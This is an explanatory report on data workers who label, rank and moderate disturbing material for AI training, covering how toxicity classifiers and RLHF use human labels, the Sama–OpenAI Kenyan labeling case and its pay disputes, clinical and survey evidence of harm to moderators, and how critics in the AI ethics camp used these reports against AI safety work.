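# Reports on Data Workers in the Dispute Between AI Ethics and AI Safety

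## The two camps and the safety methods that need human labelers

Data workers are paid to label, rank, write or review the material that developers use to train and test AI systems. Some of that material is violent or sexual, because a developer who wants a chatbot to avoid such text needs examples that a person has read and marked. The work became widely known after *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported in TIME magazine that people in Kenya had done it for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Critics have since used such reports to make a harm-shifting argument, the claim that a safety method protects users by exposing low-paid workers to the harm instead. That argument became part of an older dispute between two loose groups, the AI ethics camp and the AI safety camp, which both want to reduce the harm AI does but disagree about which harms to address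 first.

### What each camp worries about

The AI ethics camp consists of researchers and advocates who give priority to the harms that AI systems and companies cause now, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation. Its main academic venues are two conferences that began in 2018, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. One of its best-known institutions is the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded after co-leading Google's Ethical AI team. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the camp's ideas to applied ethics, critical theory and the social study of science. If a hiring program turns down women, someone from this tradition asks who built it, what past decisions it was built from, and whose interests it serves.

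The AI safety camp consists of researchers, funders and laboratories who prioritize preventing loss of control or catastrophe from advanced AI. Much of its founding concern came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who warned that a machine far more capable than people might pursue a goal nobody intended. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this concern into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from collecting its reward without doing the job. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, has shaped the camp's priorities. The camp's institutions include the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, safety teams inside companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the web forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

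Roytburg and Miller describe a long-standing complaint from each side. People in the ethics camp make the distraction argument, that talk of future catastrophe draws attention and resources away from present harms. Engineers answer that people who call for "justice" or "inclusivity" seldom say what to change in a model.

Data labor appears in both the ethics and the safety literature. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) sorted 3,555 papers by the risks and remedies they discuss. Their categories for the ethics papers include "crowdworker abuse" as a risk. Their categories for the safety papers include learning preferences from human feedback as a remedy, which requires crowdworkers. Labor is not a long-standing cause of the ethics camp, though. In *The Exploited Labor Behind Artificial Intelligence*, Williams, Miceli and Gebru complained that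 researchers on their own side had mostly worked on removing bias from data and making models fair, and urged them to put the exploitation of workers at the center.

Many people fit both camps or neither. Roytburg and Miller started from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences, of which only 6,442, about 6 percent, dealt with safety or ethics. Among authors with at least two of those 6,442 papers, 51 percent had used the vocabulary of both fields. The figure is generous, because one paper on fairness and another on robustness are enough to count, whatever the author thinks about catastrophe. Collaboration looks much more divided, with 83.1 percent of co-authorship links staying within a group. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that 95.4 percent of papers did not seriously engage with the other field, so in print the camps mostly ignore each other and are rarely openly hostile. Data workers' own organizations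 fit neither camp well. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025), written with members of the African Content Moderators Union, stresses that these workers accept the work itself and object to the conditions.

The safety methods at issue do not clearly belong to one camp either. Laboratories classify hate speech filters as safety work, though the ethics camp has long documented the harm they address. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a paper from OpenAI's alignment team, cites, among its reasons for retraining language models, a 2021 paper that Gebru co-wrote.

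### How a toxicity classifier works

A toxicity classifier is a model trained on labeled examples to detect violent, sexual or hateful material. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built one.

1. **Collect text.** The team sampled what passed through OpenAI's own products and masked personal details. It added public web text, and for rare subjects such as self-harm it had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, write passages to order.
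2. **Write category rules.** There were five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment), some with grades of severity, so that a threat against an ethnic group ranks above an insulting stereotype. Staff refined the rules in regular sessions on borderline passages and on those where annotators and auditors had disagreed. Somebody therefore reread the hardest cases.
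3. **Label the passages.** Annotators read each one and marked the categories it fell under. This is the main point of exposure, and some passages get several readers. Auditors checked samples from every category. The team also trained models on separate halves of the data to find labels that looked wrong, and if more than 30 percent of an audited portion proved mistaken, every flagged passage went back for a second labeling.
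4. **Train the detector.** The model learns to give a new passage a score for each of eight categories. Nobody has to read anything while this runs. Before release, staff do some red teaming, which means trying deliberately to make a model fail or produce harmful output in order to find and fix its faults.
5. **Run it.** The finished classifier checks what users type and what the chatbot answers. It can also strip matching text from the data that will train future models. Software now does the reading, apart from the fresh samples that people label to keep it up to date.

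The way the team chose passages for labeling affects how much disturbing text a worker sees in a day. Only 3.4 percent of passages drawn at random from ordinary traffic received any undesired label. Markov and colleagues therefore used active learning, in which they selected passages that the current version of the classifier scored as probably undesired or classified with low confidence, and added some random ones. This raised the undesired share to about 40 percent, or roughly 800 passages in a batch of 2,000 instead of 68.

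Active learning increases the density of undesired text that workers read, but this does not mean that it multiplies the total harm. To find 800 undesired passages by random sampling, workers would have to read about 23,500 passages. They would still read 800 undesired ones, with far more harmless text in between. "Undesired" is also a broad label that covers legal erotica and insults. Extremely graphic violence made up 4.27 percent of the actively chosen samples, compared with 0.25 percent of the random ones.

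Markov and colleagues also connect the classifier to the safety camp's long-term goals, suggesting that such tools could one day help make very capable systems reliable where the stakes are high. In 2022, however, the company used the classifier to keep a commercial product within its content rules.

### How RLHF works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, tunes a model toward the answers people prefer. Researchers first developed it for simulated robots and Atari games. Ouyang and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

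They began by having workers write good answers to sample requests, and trained the model to imitate them. Then came the comparisons. In the simplest form a worker sees a request and two answers, A and B, and picks the better one. (Ouyang and colleagues showed between four and nine answers at a time and asked for a ranking, which is quicker: nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs.) A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a numerical score, written r. The scores connect to the choices through one formula:

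P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a worker will pick A about 73 times in 100. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 also give 0.73, and equal scores give 0.5.

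During training, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given to the worker's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the worker picked A and 1.31 if the worker picked B. If the worker picked B, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses them. Over tens of thousands of requests, the scores begin to track the workers' judgments, as far as those judgments are consistent. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 72.6 percent of the time.

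In the last stage, the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to score higher. A penalty keeps the chatbot from changing too much from the version that imitated the workers. This stage used 31,000 requests and no human labels.

In RLHF, disturbing text reaches the people who write answers to ugly requests and those who compare answers, who must read the bad answer as closely as the good one. InstructGPT's labelers also flagged sexual content, violent content and encouragement of self-harm, but most requests were ordinary, and these flags were too rare to show a statistically significant difference between models. The testing was probably worse, because labelers rated the models' replies to 1,729 prompts from a collection built to provoke toxic text. Red teaming is presumably worse still, because the worker is trying to get a harmful answer.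 *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) counts it as a form of data work. How much disturbing text workers read in an RLHF project therefore depends on its requests, whereas people building a classifier seek such text out. Some developers also replace part of the human comparison with AI feedback, which is judgments by a model that follows written principles.

How much the labelers' reading improves safety is disputed. When instructed to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it showed no significant improvement on two tests of bias. In *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?*, Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024) accept that the technique has improved language models but argue that it falls far short of making them safe or ethical. If they are right, some of the exposure to harmful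 material that companies justify as safety work serves only to make the product more pleasant.

### From laboratory to worker

AI companies do not usually employ data workers themselves. They buy the work through crowdsourcing platforms, where scattered individuals do small tasks from home, or through outsourcing firms, which employ data workers and sell their labor to developers. *The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) separates these two routes, but the distinction has become less clear. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) describes platforms that began as open marketplaces and now also recruit, train and supervise teams for particular clients, partly because companies with confidential data distrust an anonymous crowd.

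In the Kenyan case, OpenAI signed contracts with Sama, a San Francisco firm with staff in Kenya, Uganda and India, and Sama employed the labelers. OpenAI told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for managing the labelers' pay and mental health provision. Anthropic has described its own arrangements similarly. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers build their models, quotes the company as saying that the platforms it uses are "responsible for engaging and managing data workers".

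Formally, the intermediary sets the wage and arranges the counseling. On an open marketplace even this is doubtful, because the platform treats workers as independent businesses and no one acts as their employer. The laboratory still has a good deal of power over both wages and counseling, and the intermediary seems to make these decisions within limits that the laboratory sets. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues, 2026) points out that clients control how long the partnership lasts, what the work must look like and how the firm carries it out. An outsourcing firm pays wages and therapists from the price its client has agreed to, and a client that wants better conditions can ask for them. The paper cites research in which conditions at such firms improved after outsiders, especially clients, intervened.

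The workers who do the labeling vary more than the Kenyan case suggests. For an early RLHF project, Anthropic hired people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and later through the freelancing site Upwork. According to *Decoding Alignment*, more than 70 percent of them had a university degree. OpenAI found its 40 or so InstructGPT contractors through Upwork and the labeling company Scale AI. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that most data workers in poorer countries work through global platforms as independent providers. But much of the detailed evidence about working conditions comes from outsourcing firms, whose workers share an office and can organize.

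Even there, documents are hard to get. Tighanimine and colleagues worked with moderators in Kenya and Nigeria who had signed strict confidentiality agreements without receiving a copy. The moderators used European data protection law to obtain their own contracts. Fairwork, a project that scores employers on labor standards, had examined contracts earlier with Sama's cooperation. Sama at first met none of the thresholds. It then made 24 changes to its policies and scored 5 out of 10 in 2023, but dropped to 3 in the 2024/2025 follow-up.

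## What reporters and clinicians found about harm to labelers

For the TIME investigation of January 2023, Perrigo read hundreds of pages of internal documents from Sama and OpenAI, including payslips. Data workers rarely have such documents themselves. He also interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the OpenAI project, all of whom spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods. Perrigo had written about the moderators Sama employed for Facebook in February 2022. He explained in Columbia Journalism Review's *Uncovering the labor exploitation that powers AI* (2023) that he learned OpenAI had also been a client only after that story came out.

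### The figures and who disputes them

From November 2021, OpenAI sent Sama tens of thousands of passages to label for its toxicity classifier. Many described child sexual abuse, torture, murder or suicide in detail. About three dozen workers labeled them in three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Most were "agents", the most junior grade, who received a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings (about $170) a month, a monthly bonus of around $70 for handling explicit material, and commission for speed and accuracy. After tax, agents earned at least $1.32 an hour, and up to $1.44 if they beat every target. The quality analysts who checked their labels could take home up to $2 an hour. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work.

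Three of the employees said Sama expected them to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Each passage ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. All four said the work had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions of a scene he had read, which described bestiality in front of a child. They were entitled to see counselors but found the sessions unhelpful, and they could seldom attend because Sama pressed them to be more productive.

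Both companies confirmed that Sama had done this work, but they contested or disclaimed much of the rest. OpenAI called the work a necessary step in making its tools safer.

| | Workers and documents, per Perrigo | Sama | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 | Set no productivity targets |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 | Left pay to Sama |
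| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers had only group sessions on offer | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, at any time | Understood that one-to-one counseling was available |
| Limits on exposure | Not covered | Not covered | Understood that exposure had a limit and that workers could opt out without penalty |

The pay figures are the best-supported part of Perrigo's account, since he had payslips and Sama declined to say which jobs paid anything near $3.74. Sama fairly replied that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and team leaders, so the gap between $12.50 and $1.32 was not all profit. On the quota and the counseling, Perrigo relied on three or four employees, whose accounts were disputed by Sama, a company with a reputation to protect. The two accounts of counseling may both be true, because workers who earn commission for speed can have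 a right to see a therapist at any time and still lose money by going.

Some retellings of Perrigo's article added complaints that do not appear in it. Popular Science's *Building ChatGPT's AI content filters devastated workers' mental health*, for example, reported that the labelers had worked far past their assigned hours.

The project ended about eight months early, and the parties disagree about why. In February 2022 Sama began a pilot in which it collected sexual and violent images for OpenAI, apparently for a purpose unrelated to ChatGPT. It delivered 1,400 images for $787.50, and a billing document lists some of them under OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said it had never wanted such images and had not opened the files. Sama said it canceled all its work for OpenAI because OpenAI had added instructions that covered illegal categories. But four employees said managers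 had told them the reason was Perrigo's own story about the Facebook moderators. Three days after TIME published that story, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the firm would wind down the OpenAI work.

Whatever the reason, the labelers lost income. Most moved to projects without the $70 bonus, a cut of about 29 percent for an agent on basic salary and bonus. Others lost their jobs. One employee recalled that when managers said they did not want to expose staff to such material again, the staff answered that the work was how they provided for their families. Any proposal to end the harm by ending the work has to address the workers' need for that income.

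### Pay per passage and the price of doubling it

An hourly wage does not show how much disturbing text a worker reads to earn it, but dividing a shift's pay by the number of passages read gives a rough rate per passage.

- **On the workers' figures**, an agent on $1.32 an hour earns $11.88 in nine hours. That is 4.8 cents a passage at 250 passages and 7.9 cents at 150. An agent on $1.44 who reads 150 gets 8.6 cents.
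- **On Sama's figures**, a worker earns between $13.14 and $33.66 in nine hours and reads 70 passages, which gives 19 to 48 cents a passage.

Sama's lowest rate per passage is more than twice the workers' highest, mostly because the two sides give different numbers of passages. Their lowest hourly wages differ by only 14 cents. The disputed quota therefore affects the rate per passage more than the disputed wages do, and it also determines how much a person had to read.

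A quota of 250 passages could not have applied to long passages. An adult reading at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute would cover about 130,000 words in nine hours without a break. That is about 520 words for each of the 250 passages, with no time to decide on a label. If most passages were near 100 words, reading all 250 would take under two hours, and the quota would be demanding but feasible.

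The size of OpenAI's contracts with Sama gives a rough sense of what better pay would have cost. OpenAI valued them at about $150,000 over the whole partnership, less than the $200,000 the two companies had originally agreed on.

$150,000 ÷ $12.50 an hour = 12,000 hours

12,000 hours × $1.32 = $15,840

On these figures, doubling the take-home pay of every labeler would have cost about $16,000, or 11 percent of the contract, and raised OpenAI's hourly price from $12.50 to $13.82. These estimates hold if everyone earned the lowest wage, the extra money reached workers without tax or a markup by Sama, and Sama paid its staff only for the hours it billed.

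That last assumption looks doubtful. Thirty-six people on nine-hour shifts would work 12,000 hours in 37 working days, yet the project ran from November to March. Perhaps some of them joined late or spent part of their time on other clients, or perhaps Sama billed only some of the hours it paid for. A payroll estimate avoids this problem. Thirty-six agents at $240 a month in salary and bonus cost $43,200 over five months, so doubling their pay would have added about the same amount, or 29 percent of the contract. For the team of about 50 that later reporters counted, it would have added $60,000, or 40 percent.

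So doubling pay would have cost between $16,000 and $60,000. Even $60,000 is small for OpenAI, which was reportedly discussing a $29 billion valuation when Perrigo published. Sama could hardly have absorbed the cost unless OpenAI paid it more. Higher pay would also have left the labelers reading the same material.

### What the labelers described later

Karen Hao, then a reporter at The Wall Street Journal, traveled to Nairobi and persuaded workers from the same project to speak under their own names. *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), an episode of a podcast from the newspaper, features Alex Kairu, who labeled violent text, Mophat Okinyi, who labeled sexual text, and Bill Mulinya, who led a team of a few dozen people. At first they did not know that OpenAI was the client.

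Kairu said he had been outgoing before the project. While working on it, he had nightmares, grew afraid of crowds, and asked his brother to keep him company before he slept because he expected to wake up screaming. Okinyi had recently married a neighbor and doted on her young daughter. After months of reading about the abuse of children, he could not bear to be close to the girl, and he did not tell his wife what the job involved. One evening he came home with fish for the three of them and found that they had gone. His wife told him he had changed. She declined to comment when Hao approached her.

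Okinyi went to counseling. He said the sessions lasted 30 minutes to an hour, and the counselor asked how his day had been and what his plans were. A Sama spokeswoman replied that the company's leadership had not known of the psychological impact on workers, and that workers also had prayer and meditation rooms. An OpenAI spokesman said the company had not known that workers received only a small fraction of the fee it paid.

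Hao's account may also explain the dispute over the quota. The passages began at no more than two sentences and grew to five or six paragraphs, and workers might read hundreds in a day. A quota of 250 is easy to believe for two-sentence passages, and 70 is easier to believe for long ones, so each side may have been describing a different month. This is a guess, but it fits the reading-time calculation above better than applying either figure to the whole project. The Journal's pay range of about $1.50 to $3.75 an hour is almost the same as Sama's.

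TheWrap, an entertainment and media news site, interviewed another worker on the project, Richard Mathenge, who put the pay at about $1 an hour. He had taken the job during the pandemic and was glad to have any work. The Guardian's *'It's destroyed me completely'* (2023) reported that 51 moderators worked on the OpenAI account, and that they complained Sama had not adequately warned them how brutal the material would be. According to the workers' petition, the material included some images as well as text. In *Empire of AI* (2025), Hao wrote more about Okinyi and about Kenyans who did piecework through Remotasks, a platform owned by the labeling company Scale AI.

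These accounts agree closely, but their sources overlap. Okinyi appears in several of them, and any of TIME's four anonymous sources may have spoken to other reporters later under their own names. The detailed descriptions of symptoms in TIME, the Journal and TheWrap come from perhaps eight people, out of a team of 36 to 51. By July 2023, Okinyi and Mulinya were also helping to build a union of more than 150 data workers, and with Kairu they had petitioned the Kenyan parliament to regulate the industry. This is no reason to doubt their stories, but it means reporters were most likely to meet the workers who had suffered most or were most willing to campaign. Nobody has published interviews with a random sample of the team.

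Interviews like these are good evidence of what the job involved and how it affected particular people. Kairu and Okinyi can compare themselves before and after, and they can connect symptoms to what they read. Okinyi's trouble, for example, was with a child, and he had been reading about children. But there is no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of the team would have developed insomnia or depression anyway, in a poor city during a pandemic.

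The workers have mixed feelings about the project. Okinyi told Hao that he was very proud to have helped make ChatGPT safe, and then asked whether what he received in return was worth it. Mathenge and his colleagues were also proud of their contribution.

### More recent accounts from Kenya

Disturbing data work continued after Sama stopped working for OpenAI, though often for other firms and products. In March 2026, 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* reported that Michael Geoffrey Asia spent eight hours a day annotating pornography for an AI data labeling company, describing what happened in each frame. He then worked a second job posing as AI sex chatbots, switching personas as an algorithm directed. Asia developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and could no longer respond sexually to his wife. He is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which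 campaigns for better pay and mental health care and against strict confidentiality agreements.

Asia's symptoms resemble Okinyi's, but the two men did different work. Okinyi labeled text so that a chatbot would refuse to write it. Asia's annotation had no obvious safety purpose, and in his second job his own work was the product. His case is therefore evidence that data labeling can do harm, but not that a safety method caused the harm. This distinction matters for the harm-shifting argument, and campaigners and reporters tend to miss it when they group all the cases together.

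In April 2026, as in early 2022, a contract ended shortly after bad publicity and workers lost their income, this time on a larger scale. Meta ended a contract with Sama for content moderation and AI training work, a month after reports had emerged that some Kenyan annotators had to watch footage from Meta's smart glasses of people using the toilet or having sex. allAfrica's *Sama to Cut Over 1,100 Jobs in Nairobi After Meta Contract Ends* put the number of redundancy notices at 1,108. Booth (2026) reported that the workers had six days' notice, according to the Oversight Lab, an organization that campaigns on technology in Africa. Sama said it had tried and failed to get an extension.

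The Oversight Lab has since called for compensation for affected data workers, investigations of the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) describes the Lab's complaint that workers have to pursue a contractor and cannot hold the company that benefits responsible.

### Psychiatric assessments of Facebook moderators

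The largest body of clinical evidence from Nairobi comes from people who did work related to labeling: they moderated Facebook for Sama, reviewing videos and images that users had posted. ITWeb Africa's *Meta contract end sparks 1 100 Sama job cuts* reports that 185 former moderators are seeking compensation, alleging unlawful dismissal and blacklisting. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, assessed 144 volunteers from this group for the case. Stockwell (2024), in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say*, reported that more than 140 were diagnosed with PTSD and other mental health conditions. The claimants' law firm filed the medical reports in court in December 2024.

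There are reasons to doubt a rate that close to 100 percent. The people assessed had volunteered, they were suing for money, and their own side had arranged the assessments. The assessments also had no comparison group, such as Sama staff who had labeled street scenes for self-driving cars.

Even if all 41 claimants who did not volunteer were healthy, at least 140 of the 185, or 76 percent, would still have had a diagnosis, so selection among the claimants cannot explain the result by itself. Selection into the lawsuit could matter more, if unwell moderators were more likely to sue. But part of the claim is about dismissal, which gave healthy moderators a reason to join too. Perrigo also reported that about 200 jobs were lost when Sama gave up Facebook moderation, so if most of the claimants had held those jobs, they made up a large share of the workers dismissed. Sampling alone can therefore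 hardly explain the high rate of illness among them.

The cause of the illness is less certain. In an affidavit quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a nonprofit that tracks companies' conduct, Kanyanya wrote that many of the moderators were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they had stopped moderating. This suggests lasting harm, but by the time he saw them they had also lived through a year of job loss and litigation, which could cause depression and anxiety even in people who had never watched violent videos. PTSD is harder to attribute to unemployment, because the diagnosis requires a traumatic event.

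Other court records support the same conclusion and have the same weakness. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* drew on sworn affidavits, internal emails and confidentiality agreements from a case brought by 30 former workers at Meta's outsourced operations. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports a large total claim, equal to 120 million shillings per claimant. These files are better evidence than an ordinary press statement because witnesses can be punished for lying under oath and the internal emails predate the claim, but lawyers still chose what to include.

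The 76 percent figure comes from people who watched real killings and abuse on video, so it may not apply to the people who labeled text for OpenAI. Perrigo told Columbia Journalism Review that he could easily see how images and videos would traumatize a moderator, but it took him a while to understand how reading could. One of his sources explained that after weeks and months of reading, the content seeps into your brain. Okinyi similarly told Hao how graphic the text became in his mind. These accounts are testimony that text can traumatize people, but they don't establish how often it does.

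A count of PTSD cases among text labelers could understate their distress. Under DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, repeated exposure to the details of traumatic events can count as a cause of PTSD, though exposure through electronic media counts only when it is part of a person's job. This covers Facebook moderators well, but the events have to be real. Some of the passages sent to Sama were erotic fiction, and GPT-3 had written others. A labeler who read mostly invented material might not qualify for the diagnosis, even with severe nightmares.

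Clinicians outside Kenya have also seen moderators with PTSD. *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) carefully describes one such patient at a hospital in Barcelona. The case is some evidence that the diagnoses in Nairobi are not unique to that city, but a single case can't show how common PTSD is among moderators.

### Surveys and experiments

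Surveys of working moderators avoid some of the problems of lawsuits, because respondents don't stand to win damages. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (2025) covers 160 of the about 200 moderators at an international company serving the entertainment industry, a high response rate of 80 percent. The moderators completed an anonymous questionnaire in English that included established scales such as the CORE-10, a short measure of psychological distress, the Secondary and Vicarious Trauma Scale, and a measure of wellbeing. They also answered questions about the content they saw and whether they used the company's wellbeing services.

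The response rate was high enough that the researchers heard from more than just the angriest workers. But they missed everyone who had already quit, and workers made ill by the job are presumably more likely to quit, so a survey of current staff tends to understate the harm. The company's trust and safety staff also passed on the link, and some moderators may have softened their answers despite the promise of anonymity. Estimates from litigants and from current employees are therefore probably biased in opposite directions.

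*Content Moderator Mental Health, Secondary Trauma, and Well-being* (2024), by Ruth Spence and colleagues, partly makes up for the missing comparison group by comparing moderators with each other. Moderators who saw distressing content more often reported more psychological distress and secondary trauma, though not lower wellbeing. Support from colleagues weakened the link. This pattern is better evidence that exposure causes symptoms than a high rate of symptoms alone, but it is not conclusive. Distressed people may remember more of the bad content, and a company may give the worst queues to staff whose conditions are worse in other ways.

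Following the same people over time would help to separate these explanations. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (2025) tracked how moderators said they felt over 18 months in a resilience program designed for them. The study was meant to examine the program, and all its participants were already moderators. To isolate the effect of the work, researchers would have to measure people before their first shift and keep following those who leave.

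Experiments give the cleanest evidence of cause, but those done so far have tested whether changing the display makes the job easier to bear, not whether the job is harmful. In *Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (2019), Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishan measured working reviewers' mood, speed and accuracy before and after the images on their screens turned gray or blurred. Grayscale significantly changed the emotional impact of the reviews and was easy to introduce. Reviewers found full blurring harder to work with.

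Anubrata Das, Brandon Dang and Matthew Lease tried to fix that problem in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier* (2020). They recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and compared six designs, including interactive ones in which the image starts blurred and workers reveal only as much as they need to make a decision. Interactive blurring reduced the emotional impact without making people slower or less accurate.

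Both experiments recorded only how people felt around the time of the task, so it is unknown whether removing color from images prevents PTSD years later. Neither method works for the text labeled at Sama, which has no color to remove and must be read to be labeled. For text, an employer has to reduce how much explicit material each person reads, for example by capping the number of explicit passages in a shift, rotating people onto other projects or using a model to label the obvious cases. The limit on exposure that OpenAI believed was in place would have been such a measure.

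Warnings can be used with text, and the labelers complained that they had not received adequate ones. But Victoria Bridgland, Payton Jones and Benjamin Bellet pooled the available experiments in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings, Content Warnings, and Content Notes* (2023) and found that a warning made people more anxious beforehand and did not make the material less upsetting. Most of the experiments tested a single encounter, whereas labelers worked shifts for months. Labelers also need a warning to decide whether to accept the job. Kairu told Hao that Sama had promised him skills and career growth, and when he joined in May 2021 the OpenAI project had not yet begun. A proper warning in November would have given him a choice, provided he could refuse without losing his income.

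### Whether RLHF exposes people to the same material

The workers at Sama labeled passages for a classifier and did not rank a chatbot's answers for RLHF. Accounts of ChatGPT often confuse the two tasks because both contributed to the same product. The TIME investigation, Hao's reporting on Sama and the Guardian's count of 51 moderators are therefore evidence about harm from labeling for classifiers, while the Nairobi diagnoses are evidence about harm from moderating social media.

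No survey or clinical study seems to have measured distress among RLHF workers specifically. The nearest research concerns red teaming. *When Testing AI Tests Us*, a 2025 paper on red-teamers' mental health, compares them with content moderators. It notes that a moderator reviews what someone else has made, while a red-teamer has to invent the provocation, document the result, judge how harmful it is, and start again. Four red-teamers from Meta asked an audience at the hacker convention DEF CON to "be kind to your red teams" because of the subjects they deal with. The paper takes its evidence of psychological harm largely from moderators, including a survey of 188 of them, so it makes a reasonable case by analogy but gives no rate for red-teamers.

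Most of the evidence on people who write prompts and rate answers consists of complaints. In January 2025 several contractors in the United States sued Scale AI, alleging that writing prompts about violence and abuse had injured them psychologically. In September 2025 Varsha Bansal reported in The Guardian on contractors who rate answers from Google's Gemini. One of them, Rachael Sawyer, was shocked that the job involved violent and sexual material, which its title and description never mentioned. Google said that such ratings help it measure its systems but do not directly change its models, so this work may have been testing and not RLHF, though raters read the same material either way.

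The news agency AFP reported that Anthropic requires its subcontractors to follow wellbeing rules for workers who deal with sensitive content, which is indirect evidence that some labelers are exposed to it. Anthropic also requires subcontractors to pay labelers at least $16 an hour, more than the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama to cover labor, office space and counselors.

Low pay in RLHF-era labeling is better documented than exposure to disturbing material. According to Columbia Journalism Review, Washington Post reporters interviewed 36 current and former freelancers for Scale AI in the Philippines and found that payments often came late or not at all. Many of those workers may never have read anything disturbing on the job. Critics can cite such reports to show that RLHF work is badly paid, but they have much less evidence that it traumatizes people than the evidence from Sama would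 suggest.

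## How critics used the reports against AI safety

Critics were writing about exploited data workers before Perrigo reported on the Kenyan labelers, and some of them had separately criticized the AI safety camp. His investigation gave them a case that connected the two subjects, because OpenAI had described the work that hurt the labelers as a step toward safer AI. Later texts use the case to support four different arguments, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

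### What the critics wrote between 2022 and 2026

In October 2022, three months before the TIME investigation, Williams, Miceli and Gebru published their essay in the magazine Noema. They faulted their own field for neglecting labor and argued that talk of sentient machines keeps the public from holding companies accountable for how they treat workers. These workers included labelers, moderators, and Amazon's warehouse staff and delivery drivers (Williams had been a driver). The essay's discussion of social media came close to the harm-shifting argument. When a platform blocks a video of a murder or of child abuse, they wrote, either a moderator has watched it or software has caught it, most likely after training on moderators' decisions. The moderators develop anxiety, depression and PTSD. Williams and colleagues blamed the platforms for this and did not mention AI safety research.

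Gebru attacked the safety camp the following month in the Wired essay *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022). She argued that money from effective altruists was shaping AI research, and that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were helping to spread harmful products in the name of safety. She also complained that companies had too few safety measures. OpenAI had restricted the sharing of realistic generated faces on social media, then lifted the restriction after newer companies such as Stability AI called such measures "paternalistic". The essay does not mention data workers, but when it appeared on a forum for effective altruists, one commenter included the exploitation of labor to produce datasets in a list of problems that people who shared Gebru's concerns could work on.

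After the TIME investigation, critics gave labor more prominence. In March 2023 Gebru and three of her co-authors on "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper that had warned about large language models, answered an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes their list of present dangers, which begins with "worker exploitation and massive data theft". Gebru's institute, DAIR, published the reply as *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, with a summary that calls on regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labor practices. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes one of the four, Margaret Mitchell, as calling it a privilege to ignore active harms. But the list ties exploitation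 to products "that profit a handful of entities", so this complaint is about the industry's business, not its safety methods.

Gebru explicitly connected labor to safety that summer in *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a live Truthdig event with the philosopher Émile P. Torres on July 28, 2023. When an audience member asked about the underclass of people who feed data to AI systems, Gebru contrasted Hao's report on the Kenyan labelers with OpenAI's announcement of a large group to align artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of what people can do. She said the company was exploiting and traumatizing workers while it talked about saving everyone. In Truthdig's transcript, she describes the labelers as filtering ChatGPT's outputs, but they had stopped working months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and their labels were used to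 train a classifier.

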